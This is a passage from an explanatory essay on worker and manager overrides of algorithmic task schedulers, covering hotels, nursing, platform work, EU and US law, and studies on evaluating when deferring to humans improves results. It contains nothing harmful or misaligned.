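People added value when they made the final decision but not when they wrote guidance for the language model to follow. With guidance, the model scored slightly lower than it did alone, though the difference could be due to chance. This is a reason not to build a scheduler that collects occasional comments from workers and leaves the rest to a language model. Baek and colleagues caution that better models, or more frequent and structured guidance, might narrow or reverse the gap.

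They also tested the software without people on 1,320 cases. The language model with the formula's advice scored 0.538, compared with 0.494 for the model alone and 0.445 for the formula alone. But the model sometimes treated random variation as a real change in demand. When demand was steady, the model alone scored 0.653, compared with 0.802 for the formula. The model also barely increased its stock when running out became more costly relative to holding stock.

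When delivery times were fixed, the best results came from having the language model estimate demand and the formula calculate the order. When some orders never arrived, this arrangement scored 0.218, because the formula can't account for lost orders. Letting the model change the final order raised the score to 0.385. Similarly, a scheduler with no way to represent a broken elevator can't use a report of one, however well a language model interprets it, so someone would have to be able to change the schedule itself.

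No published field test appears to have used a language model to question workers and then given their answers to a task scheduler. StaffPro, which builds worker profiles from comments, comes close, but its workers were simulated. A useful trial would compare having attendants report aloud, having them fill in a simple form, and letting them choose the order of their own tasks. It would also count the time they spend answering.

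### Unpaid questions and ignored answers

Answering questions is work, but a hotel that measures output in rooms gives no credit for it. Forty half-minute questions take 20 minutes, or nearly 5% of the 420 minutes of cleaning that the Palm Springs resort expected of Luz Nuñez each day. The hotel should give credits for that time. This would also make managers more cautious about adding questions, since each one would reduce the number of rooms cleaned.

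Employers may underestimate the harm routine forms do. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) surveyed staff at a large German bakery chain about the time and value of its checklists. The chain then dropped two of the most time-consuming and least valued checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. In those stores, sales rose and far fewer managers left, with no measurable increase in workplace problems. Those checklists were meant to monitor staff, so questions that help workers might do less harm. But workers would probably resent a question about soiled rooms just as much if it felt like another check on them.

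Workers have reason to worry about how an employer will use their answers. An attendant who estimates an hour for a room and takes 75 minutes has created a record of being slow. One who often reports bad rooms may look like a complainer. If she protects herself by always answering "no", the question takes up her time without improving the schedule. An employer that wants honest estimates should keep them out of performance reviews and measure their accuracy across the whole group.

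Workers also tire of being asked and then ignored. In the eight-room example, asking took one minute and saved two. If attendants grew so tired of being ignored that they reported only half of the soiled rooms, asking would save only one minute, leaving no net gain. The app should show what each answer changed or explain why the plan stayed the same. WashU's *AI tool helps make trustworthy, explainable scheduling decisions* describes a tool that similarly explains to students why it recommends particular courses. Employers should delete questions whose answers almost never change the plan.

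## Who should be able to override, and on what terms?

Workers will sometimes notice something that even a scheduler's best questions didn't cover, so someone must be able to change the plan. The employer has to decide who can do this, how much they can change, and what happens to them and their colleagues afterward.

### From choosing the order to stopping the system

Discretion comes in narrower and wider forms. The wider ones let in more knowledge but affect more people.

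| The worker may | Knowledge this lets in | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the order of assigned tasks | Which room is free, where the cart is, how tired the worker is | Anyone waiting for a particular task |
| Swap tasks with a colleague | What each of them does well or can't manage today | The colleague, and anyone relying on a balanced team |
| Decline a task | That it is unsafe, blocked or unnecessary | Whoever does it instead, and the customer |
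| Pause the system | That the software itself has gone wrong | Everyone whose work it plans |

Letting workers choose the order of their rooms causes the least trouble because nobody else gets an extra task. However, the front desk is less able to predict when a given room will be ready. A hotel can limit this problem by marking the few rooms with a deadline, such as the promised room in the eight-room example, and letting workers clean the rest in any order.

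Swaps let workers use what they know about themselves and each other. Suppose Ana is assigned a room with a heavy sofa bed, which would take her 50 minutes because her shoulder is sore but would take Bea 35. Bea is assigned a suite she has never seen, which would take her 40 minutes but would take Ana, who knows it, 30. Swapping the two rooms cuts the total from 90 minutes to 65. Because both have to agree, neither can simply pass an unpleasant room to the other, although a newcomer may find it hard to say no to a veteran. A swap can also harm people outside it. Two nurses might trade shifts and leave a ward without anyone experienced that night, so the software should check qualifications and staffing before it confirms the trade.

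Declining a task shows that something is wrong with the assignment but not what would be better, and a single reject button records every refusal the same way. An attendant who rejects a room because her back is sore means that someone else should clean it. If she rejects it because the linen is missing, she means that the room should wait, and if the guest has declined service, nobody needs to clean it.

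Pausing the system is the most disruptive option, but it is right when a fault affects many assignments at once, such as when workers can't accept new tasks. Toyota's factories limit disruption by having a worker who sees a problem pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. A scheduler could work similarly, with any worker able to put a single assignment on hold immediately and a shift leader able to suspend the software for a whole floor. The employer would also need a plan for the next hour, such as a printed task list, because switching off the scheduler isn't safe if nobody can work without it.

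### Terms that make a right usable

Workers who have a right to override may be afraid to use it, as the hotel attendants who turned down a reject button expected. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) similarly report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Workers can also be penalized without formal punishment. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been sick or on strike.

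Quotas can have the same effect as penalties. An attendant who must earn 420 credits and waits half an hour for linen falls 30 credits short, even though waiting was the right decision. Unless the hotel credits the half hour, she will start a room she can't finish.

The time workers have to respond also matters. A driver with 15 seconds can judge a fare but can't find out whether a road is closed. Giving every driver a minute would leave riders waiting, so fast dispatch works better with limits that drivers set in advance. A nurse who sees a shift with a poor mix of staff on next month's roster has days to object, enough time to talk to the person who can change it.

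Employers often require a reason for each override. This discourages careless refusals and helps the scheduler learn, but choosing from a long list of reasons takes time, and if the list is too short, people have to pick one that isn't true. It seems sensible to ask for more explanation as the effect on others grows. An attendant who cleans room 304 before room 301 shouldn't have to explain herself. Someone who declines a task should say whether it is blocked, unsafe or better suited to a colleague, and someone who pauses a whole floor should talk to a person.

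An employer can also give each worker a limited number of overrides that need no reason and carry no penalty. Suppose an attendant sees five chances in a week to change her assignments. Four would save 40, 25, 10 and 5 minutes, and the fifth would lose 10. Each change takes five minutes of a dispatcher's time. If she makes all five, the hotel saves 70 minutes but uses 25 of the dispatcher's, for a net saving of 45. If she may make only two and picks the best, it saves 65 and uses 10, for a net saving of 55. The limit helps only if she can tell which changes matter most. She might also use her last override on Friday because it is about to expire, or have none left when the elevator breaks. Refusals of blocked or unsafe tasks therefore shouldn't count toward the limit.

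Finally, somebody has to do the work a worker declines. If ten attendants each have a full list of half-hour rooms, every declined room keeps a colleague half an hour longer. If the hotel keeps an eleventh attendant free for four hours, that person can take eight rooms. Spare capacity costs money, but without it considerate workers won't use the right to decline.

### Managers' overrides and workers' overrides

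Many employers that speak of human control mean that a manager can change the schedule. Jianu, Ashton and Lugosi (2025), in *Integrating algorithmic management in hotels*, give the example of managers who assign fewer rooms to attendants with back problems or give particular suites to particular workers. A manager is better placed than an attendant to make these changes because they move rooms from one worker to another.

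The manager usually wasn't in the corridor when the guest left, so he or she has to hear about it from the worker, believe it and act before the information is out of date. One dispatcher for 38 attendants can do this for a flooded bathroom, but not every time an attendant wants to change the order of rooms to clean.

Workers' and managers' interests also differ. A worker who overrides the software often has to live with the result, by walking farther or staying later. A manager can override it in ways that make more work for others, such as giving a fifteenth room to someone who had finished early. Letting managers override the software therefore doesn't protect workers from bad assignments, and may lead to more of them.

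Who decides should depend on who else is affected. Workers can choose the order of their own tasks without asking. Swaps need both workers' agreement and an automatic check, and moving work between people who haven't agreed to it needs a manager's approval. In an emergency, though, the person at the bedside or in the car should be able to stop and explain afterward.

### Letting people make small changes

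Discretion can also make people more willing to use software at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast how well students had done on a standardized math test and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model's forecasts or rely entirely on their own. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points.

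About a third of participants chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, or change 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. About 70% chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, compared with just under half when they couldn't adjust them at all.

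People who chose the model generally forecast better than they would have alone, so a little freedom improved results even though their changes reflected no special knowledge. The condition with 10 changes resembles a budget of overrides, and the others resemble a limit on how far a worker may depart from the plan. For example, a scheduler could let an attendant move any room up or down two places.

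The experiments are a limited guide to scheduling because participants decided once whether to use the model, whereas an employee usually has no choice. There is also a risk that employers will offer workers a token choice to win their cooperation. For example, if the fourth floor has no linen until 10:30, an attendant who can move each room by two places in the schedule may still have to start there before the linen arrives.

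### Zara's managers and the price tool

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, gave managers much more freedom. Its software recommended markdowns during clearance sales, and one manager in each country set the prices. In a 2008 pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines their decisions over seven sales campaigns.

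Managers had previously set prices by how soon the stock would run out, and many kept doing so. The software was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale, which can mean holding a price and selling more slowly at first. Managers tended to cut prices when it recommended waiting. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week the stock was likely to last, and 6.8% more likely for each extra price they had to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

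The managers who more often overrode the algorithm's recommendations earned less revenue, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*. That alone doesn't prove the overrides were mistakes, since managers in difficult markets may both override more and sell less. But together with the pilot, it suggests that many overrides reflected an old habit rather than private information. The finding about workload also supports this, because a manager with more prices to set has less time to think about each one.

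Zara kept adherence voluntary and tried to raise it by changing what managers saw on screen. It first showed them the revenue measure that the software was maximizing, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so they could tell whether a figure was good. With both changes, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. A hotel could similarly show attendants how long guests waited and how that compares with a normal day, since an attendant who sees only her own list can't know what the scheduler is designed to optimize.

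Even then, franchise managers rejected more than 40% of recommendations. The study examined managers who set prices for a whole country, so it provides little evidence about a worker who has just seen that a room is flooded.

### Advice for people who follow only some of it

If people will depart from some instructions anyway, the software can plan for it. Most optimization software assumes that people will carry out the whole plan. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2024) model a person who follows each recommendation with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done without it. They prove that when people follow only some of the recommendations, the plan that is best under full compliance can be far worse than giving no advice.

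An invented example shows how. A scheduler tells Ana to leave her floor and help upstairs, then tells Ben to take over her rooms. If both comply, guests wait 30 minutes less in total. If Ana goes and Ben doesn't take over, they wait 30 minutes more. If Ana stays, nothing changes. When each follows an instruction with probability *p*, the expected saving is

*p*[30*p* − 30(1 − *p*)] = *p*(60*p* − 30).

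A simpler plan changes only Ana's schedule, moving one of her rooms earlier. It saves 15 minutes if she follows it, so its expected saving is 15*p* minutes. With full compliance, the first plan saves twice as much. The two plans are equally good at 75% compliance, and at 70% the first saves 8.4 minutes and the simpler one 10.5. Below 50%, the first plan makes guests wait longer than they would have without any advice.

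An employer could take this as a reason either to enforce the ambitious plan or to choose one that still works when someone departs from it. The second is safer when workers know things the employer doesn't. The model treats departures as random, but Ben may have stayed where he was because a guest had collapsed in the hallway.

### The case for enforcement

Employers have good arguments for limiting overrides. In several studies, including those of the radiologists who reordered their queues and the merchants who kept products on the shelf, people's changes made results worse on average. Jianu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of hotel pricing by Garcia and colleagues, in which prices set entirely by the algorithm significantly outperformed those set by managers.

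Employers also have reason to limit overrides because they need to coordinate work. Front-desk staff can promise a guest a room at 2:00 only if they can rely on someone to clean it by then, and assigning ride-hailing trips in batches works only if most drivers accept theirs. Applying the same rule to everyone can also be fairer to newcomers than allowing informal overrides, which confident or senior workers may use most.

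Enforcement can also protect workers from their managers. Software that blocks a nurse's seventh shift in a row, or prevents a picker from being left in one job for ten hours, is useful because a busy supervisor can't override it. Nobody should be able to assign an unqualified nurse to intensive care, even when the ward is short-staffed.

Amazon argues that it can't measure its algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow the algorithm's recommendations. This is partly right, because if managers change a third of the recommendations, the day's results reflect both the algorithm's decisions and their own. But this supports enforcing the recommendations in some places for a limited time, not everywhere permanently.

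An employer can enforce the scheduler's decisions on deadlines, qualifications and the division of work between people, where the arguments for enforcement are strongest. It can leave workers to decide the order of their own tasks and what to do about blocked or unsafe ones. The arguments are weakest there, because the order of one person's tasks affects few others, and enforcement can't make a blocked task possible or an unsafe one safe.

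### European law on platform work

The main new European rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organize work through apps, such as Uber and Deliveroo, but not a hotel or hospital that schedules its own staff.

The directive provides for overrides, but it gives the power to people the platform chooses. A platform must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee its automated decisions and override them. It may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for doing their job. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account.

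Drivers and couriers can ask for the reasons behind any decision that an automated system took or supported, including one about their assignments, and can discuss it with a contact person. They can also request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. This could help a driver who lost access to work after refusing a dangerous pickup, but it doesn't help at the moment of refusal, because the driver can't wait two weeks for an answer.

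The protection from retaliation has the same limit. Platforms may not punish people for complaining or for using their rights under the directive, but declining a trip isn't one of those rights. A driver with an employment relationship has a somewhat better argument under the safety rules, which forbid platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. A court could decide that penalizing a driver for refusing an unsafe trip breaks those rules.

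The directive also bars platforms from using these systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, which affects how they may ask for reasons. A button labeled "unavailable for this trip" would be safer than one labeled "too stressed to drive", which might be unlawful.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put all this into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 of the 27 missed it. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany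 and Denmark, hadn't published a draft law. Germany's upper house had urged the government to produce one (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Countries that miss the deadline may face fines from the EU's Court of Justice. Workers still have data-protection law, under which Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

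### The AI Act and task allocation

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to allocate tasks based on people's individual behavior or personal traits. That probably includes a hotel scheduler that sends hard rooms to the fastest attendants, but probably not one that ranks rooms by checkout time. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, routine, low-impact tools can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if they profile workers, for example by evaluating their performance or reliability. A scheduler that estimates each worker's accuracy to decide when to defer could therefore face stricter rules than one that never defers.

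The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. The employer must give this role to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. That person could be the charge nurse or an analyst at headquarters. The requirement does not itself give the power to the nurse who received the assignment.

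These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them, partly because technical standards weren't ready. They will apply to workplace systems from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

### American law, and the right to leave danger

California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions, including the assignment of work, and to have a person review the software's output before relying mainly on it to discipline or dismiss someone. It would not have given attendants the right to change the order of their rooms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, saying it was too broad.

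Warehouse quota laws go further, but only on the pace of work. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since 2022, requires employers to disclose quotas and bars them from punishing workers for missing a quota that prevents them from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. A picker can therefore slow down to lift a heavy box safely, but must still follow the assigned route.

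None of these laws on algorithms and quotas gives workers a general right to depart from an assignment. The closest protections come from older health and safety rules. A 1989 EU directive protects workers who leave their workstation in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld a similar federal rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), after two maintenance workers refused to step onto a mesh screen from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. These rules could cover a driver in front of a flooded underpass if the driver is legally an employee. They don't cover an attendant who knows a faster way around the floor, so she needs an employer's policy or a union contract like the ones in Las Vegas.

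### What a works council won, and what it didn't

German employees can negotiate through works councils, elected bodies that represent a workplace's staff. An employer needs the council's approval before introducing technology that can monitor performance. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) follows one such negotiation at a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees. The company wanted to put sensors on workers and around its sites so that software could analyze how the workers walked, bent, lifted and waited.

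The company and the central works council first tried the system at four sites, with the consent of each local council. They then agreed that participation would be voluntary and the data anonymous, and that nobody would measure workers during breaks or use the results to judge individuals. The agreement also ruled out real-time monitoring, although the software was capable of it. Managers also promised not to cut staff.

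Workers had some power while the company was collecting data. Process engineers said that workers who distrusted the measurements left the sensors off, removed them or deliberately worked more slowly. Managers therefore had a practical reason to win their trust. Some workers still called themselves "lab rats", and those who accepted the system did so mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders.

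Once the company had its data, engineers and local managers decided what to change, such as the layout, machines and shelving. They had surveyed workers about problems at the start but didn't involve them in choosing the solutions. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that negotiation prevented the system from becoming a tool of individual surveillance, but knowledge still moved from the shop floor to headquarters. The researchers formally interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists but spoke to workers only informally, during two days on site, so workers may have had more influence, or more complaints, than the study records.

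The agreement gave workers a right to refuse measurement. It didn't cover refusing assignments because the software didn't assign work. A council negotiating over a task scheduler would need different terms. It could ask for the right to choose the order of tasks, credit for time lost when tasks are blocked, spare staff to take refused work, and a seat at the meetings where managers change the scheduler's settings.

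App couriers may not be able to negotiate through a works council. Parekh and Bell report in *EU Platform Work Directive* that Germany's Federal Labour Court held in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council. The court reasoned that control through an app doesn't replace the local organizational leadership the law requires. German couriers may therefore find it harder to elect someone to negotiate over the software as it replaces more of their local managers.

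## How can anyone tell whether deferring was right?

When workers and managers bargain over overrides, each side wants to show that the results support it. The records can't show which side is right by themselves, because they include how long guests waited under the order the housekeeper used but not how long they would have waited under the other order. Statisticians call all the possible results of a decision, including the ones that didn't happen, its potential outcomes.

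Deferring on a time estimate is usually easy to evaluate. If the software allows 30 minutes for room 404, the housekeeper says an hour and the room takes 62 minutes, the housekeeper was closer. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that an analyst can calculate the gain from deferring in each case if the software's and the person's answers are both on file and the right answer is known. The order in which rooms are cleaned is harder to evaluate because, even if the hotel has the software's order on file, it doesn't know how that order would have turned out.

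The hotel can sometimes estimate when each room would have been ready under the software's schedule by replaying the day on a computer with the actual cleaning times. But the estimate is only as reliable as the records. If nobody logged that the linen arrived late, the replay would start the fourth floor on time, and the hotel would credit the software with a schedule that nobody could have carried out.

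### Why the obvious comparison misleads

The obvious approach is to compare days when workers overrode the software with days when they followed it. In an invented example, a housekeeper follows the software on 80 ordinary mornings and uses her own order on 20 difficult ones. The hotel sees only the waiting times in bold.

| Mornings | Number | Average wait, software's order | Average wait, her order |
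|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | **20 min** | 25 min |
| Difficult | 20 | 90 min | **60 min** |

Guests waited 60 minutes when she overrode the software and 20 when she followed it, so her overrides seem to add 40 minutes. In fact, each one saved 30. The observed difference combines the effect of the overrides with the difference between the mornings:

60 − 20 = (60 − 90) + (90 − 20).

The last term, 70 minutes, is selection bias, which can also make overrides look better than they are. If attendants changed the order only on quiet days, their overrides would seem to save time even if they wasted it.

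A hotel can reduce the bias by comparing mornings with the same number of rooms and checkouts. This accounts for the difficulties the hotel recorded, but the housekeeper may have changed the order because of something it didn't record, so mornings that look the same in the data may still differ. The comparison therefore removes less of the bias when overrides depend more on what only the worker knew.

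A low override rate doesn't prove that the schedule is good. Suppose workers could improve 10 of every 100 assignments but change only two. The override rate is 2% whether both changes are improvements, which leaves eight missed chances, or both are mistakes, which leaves ten. It would also be 2% if the software made only two errors per 100 assignments and workers corrected both.

Counting overrides can also understate how much depends on them. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, managers' price changes accounted for about 7% of daily prices but about 15% of revenue (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*).

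### Does measuring accuracy require enforcement?

Amazon claimed in planning documents that it couldn't truly measure its staffing algorithm's accuracy without enforcing the algorithm's recommendations. According to IT之家, the documents presented managers' overrides as proof that recommendations alone don't change behavior, not as a sign of the limits of automation. Without a fair comparison, the overrides could support either view.

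The claim is wrong if accuracy means predicting the number of packages, because Amazon can compare the forecast with the number that arrive, regardless of where managers put their staff. But a good forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, the study of a spare parts chain, found that better forecast performance doesn't necessarily lead to higher profit.

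The claim is more reasonable if accuracy means that the recommended staffing works better than the staffing managers would have chosen. Amazon then needs to see what happens when managers follow the recommendations, including those they would have rejected. It can run an experiment to find out, without enforcing every recommendation. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* ran one on merchants' overrides at an automobile parts retailer.

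If Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would learn how many packages its warehouses handled under the software's plan, but not how many they would have handled with managers' changes. Comparing the months before and after enforcement wouldn't solve this, because package volumes, staff and the software change over time.

### Honoring or blocking overrides at random

A better method is to randomize which overrides take effect. When a worker proposes a change, the system records both its own plan and the worker's, then applies or blocks the change at random. The applied and blocked cases should therefore be about equally difficult on average.

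In the example above, the hotel would honor about half of the proposed changes on difficult mornings and block the rest. Guests would wait about 60 minutes on the mornings when the housekeeper used her own order and about 90 on the others. The 30-minute difference is the time her overrides actually save.

Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, usually once a week, and category managers can make the discount larger. These managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they propose the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm can vary it by country.

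Zalando first ran a pilot covering 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit commercial risk, the pilot included only the half of managers' changes that ranked lowest in a forecast of profit margins. For 15 days, the company blocked the changes for a randomly chosen group of products and allowed them for the rest. The managers didn't know about the experiment.

Blocking these changes raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because the products earned little to begin with. One half of them would have lost money on average under the managers' discounts. In the pilot, the forecast could also distinguish bad changes from less bad ones, since the gain from blocking was 58% smaller for the half it ranked higher.

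Zalando's earlier results might have led it to block every override, but it then ran a larger experiment on about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, it blocked all the managers' changes in the treatment group. Among products with an approved change, blocking raised prices by about 14% and cut revenue by 38%, with no clear effect on profit.

The average combined opposite results. Blocking reduced profit for changes that the forecast ranked in the top half and seemed to increase it for those in the bottom half, although the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company should block the changes it expects to do badly and keep the rest. A hotel or warehouse could test this too, if it first checks that its forecast can identify bad overrides.

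Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers' discounts sell stock sooner, and a coat that stays unsold at a higher price may need a deeper discount in the spring. The experiments could therefore have made blocking those discounts look better than it was. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando, though the company had no obvious reason to prefer either result.

Another limit of random blocking is that it tests only the changes people propose. To find the changes they miss, an employer can sometimes withhold the software's plan and ask workers to choose for themselves. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) includes this option in its model of how people respond to advice. The employer can then compare the results of the software alone, the worker alone and the two together.

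The results of people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together need to be compared because the combination often isn't the best. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that reported all three results, and people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16 of them. But the combination can do best when the software gives advice selectively. In an online experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions each, the best results came from people helped by an algorithm designed to influence only the cases where people were unsure, who did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

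### When random blocking is unsafe or unfair

A hospital must not decide at random whether a nurse may refuse to give fluids that she believes will harm a patient. The same applies to a driver who sees a flooded road or an attendant who says a room is unsafe. Blocking these refusals would endanger people to obtain data. Blocking an override would also be pointless when the task is impossible, such as making a bed before the linen has arrived.

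Some trials that look harmless would still be unfair. If a hotel blocks an attendant's change to the schedule, she may walk farther and finish fewer rooms, so the hotel should give her credit for the lost time and leave those shifts out of her performance record. A nurse remains professionally responsible for a patient even if a trial forces her to accept an assignment she objected to. Workers or their union should therefore agree in advance on which overrides a trial may block and who can stop it.

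Keeping the trial secret was easy at Zalando, but in a hotel it is neither fair nor practical. An attendant will notice at once when the app rejects the order she proposed. If this happens often, she may stop proposing changes, and the trial will have altered the behavior it was meant to measure. Blocking a smaller share of proposals would reduce this problem.

An employer that currently forbids overrides can allow them at a random selection of sites before introducing them everywhere. Nobody loses a right during the trial, and the sites still waiting provide the comparison.

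If the scheduler already has a rule for when to defer, the employer may not need to randomize. Suppose the software scores each decision from 0 to 100 for how likely the worker is to do better, and defers at 60 or above. Decisions that score 59 and 61 should be nearly alike, but the software makes the first and the worker makes the second. If guests wait an average of 42 minutes just below the cutoff and 36 just above it, deferring saves about six minutes for decisions near the cutoff. Palomba and colleagues apply this method, known as regression discontinuity, to seven deferral systems from earlier research.

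The result applies only near the cutoff. It doesn't measure how much the hotel gains from deferring at a score of 95, but the hotel can use it to decide which way to move the cutoff. If deferring still saves time at 60, the hotel should probably try 55. The method fails if something else changes at the same point, for example if a supervisor checks every decision that scores 60 or more.

### Judges who overrode an algorithm

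When nobody can run an experiment, the way an organization assigns its staff may provide a natural one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases.

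The law directed judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. But a judge might override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, not because she thinks she can predict misconduct better. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

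That question also lacks a comparison, because the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows whether they would have missed court. The researchers solved this in three steps.

1. They took all the defendants below a given risk score and estimated how many would have committed misconduct if judges had released every one of them. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct by 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14%.
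2. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate. A judge who released the same share of defendants as the algorithm in the example, but saw 16% misconduct, would have done two percentage points worse.
3. They calculated the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm, after allowing for chance variation in each judge's results.

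About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so banning all overrides would have prevented some useful ones.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the rest, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious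 violent crime while on release.

A hospital could use the same reasoning to study charge nurses who can call in an extra nurse. If one of them does so on 20% of shifts, the fair comparison is with software that also picks 20% of shifts for an extra nurse. This separates a charge nurse who likes having more staff from one who can tell when the ward will need them. The hospital would need to assign charge nurses to shifts more or less at random, because the comparison would be misleading if the best one always got the worst nights.

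The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to scheduling. These judges usually decided from a written report before they saw the defendant, whereas a nurse or a housekeeper is in the room. The judges also had one legal objective, which could be measured fairly well from court records. A ward has several objectives, and some of them, such as comforting a frightened patient, barely show up in the data.

The study also gives a reason not to rank individual workers. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, but most of the estimates for single judges were too imprecise to show who was good. A hotel with 50 overrides per attendant has far too few to tell which attendants override well.

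### Swapping judgments between similar cases

An employer may have the more basic question of whether workers know anything useful that isn't in the records. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this that needs only past cases. It works as follows for attendants who estimate cleaning times.

1. Find pairs of rooms that look the same to the software, for example two double rooms that each had two guests for three nights.
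2. Compare the attendant's estimates with what happened. Suppose she said 60 minutes for one room and 30 for the other, and they took 58 and 33. Her errors add up to 5 minutes.
3. Swap the two estimates. The errors now add up to 55 minutes, so the attendant could tell apart two rooms that the software couldn't.
4. Since one pair could be luck, do this for many pairs, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to swap. Then repeat the whole exercise, say 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled estimates do as well as the real ones.

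If the attendant knows nothing beyond the records, shuffling her estimates among rooms with matching records should not change their accuracy on average. If her real estimates are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled ones, she is using information that no model trained on those records could have.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had decided whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to help with the same decision. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or met a similar criterion.

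By that measure, the physicians were right 55% of the time. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%. A hospital judging only by accuracy might have concluded that the physicians added nothing.

Swapping the physicians' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. It changed nothing in the remaining pairs, for example because the physicians had admitted both patients. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions did as well as the real decisions. The physicians may have learned from talking to patients that some were taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

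Passing the test is a reason to collect the worker's information or to allow overrides in a narrow set of cases, but it doesn't justify letting the worker make every decision.

If the test compares few pairs, failing to find expertise proves little. With 100 pairs of patients, only six swaps made any difference, and the evidence for the physicians' expertise fell short of the usual standard. The method also needs close matches, which are hard to find when the software uses dozens of facts about each case.

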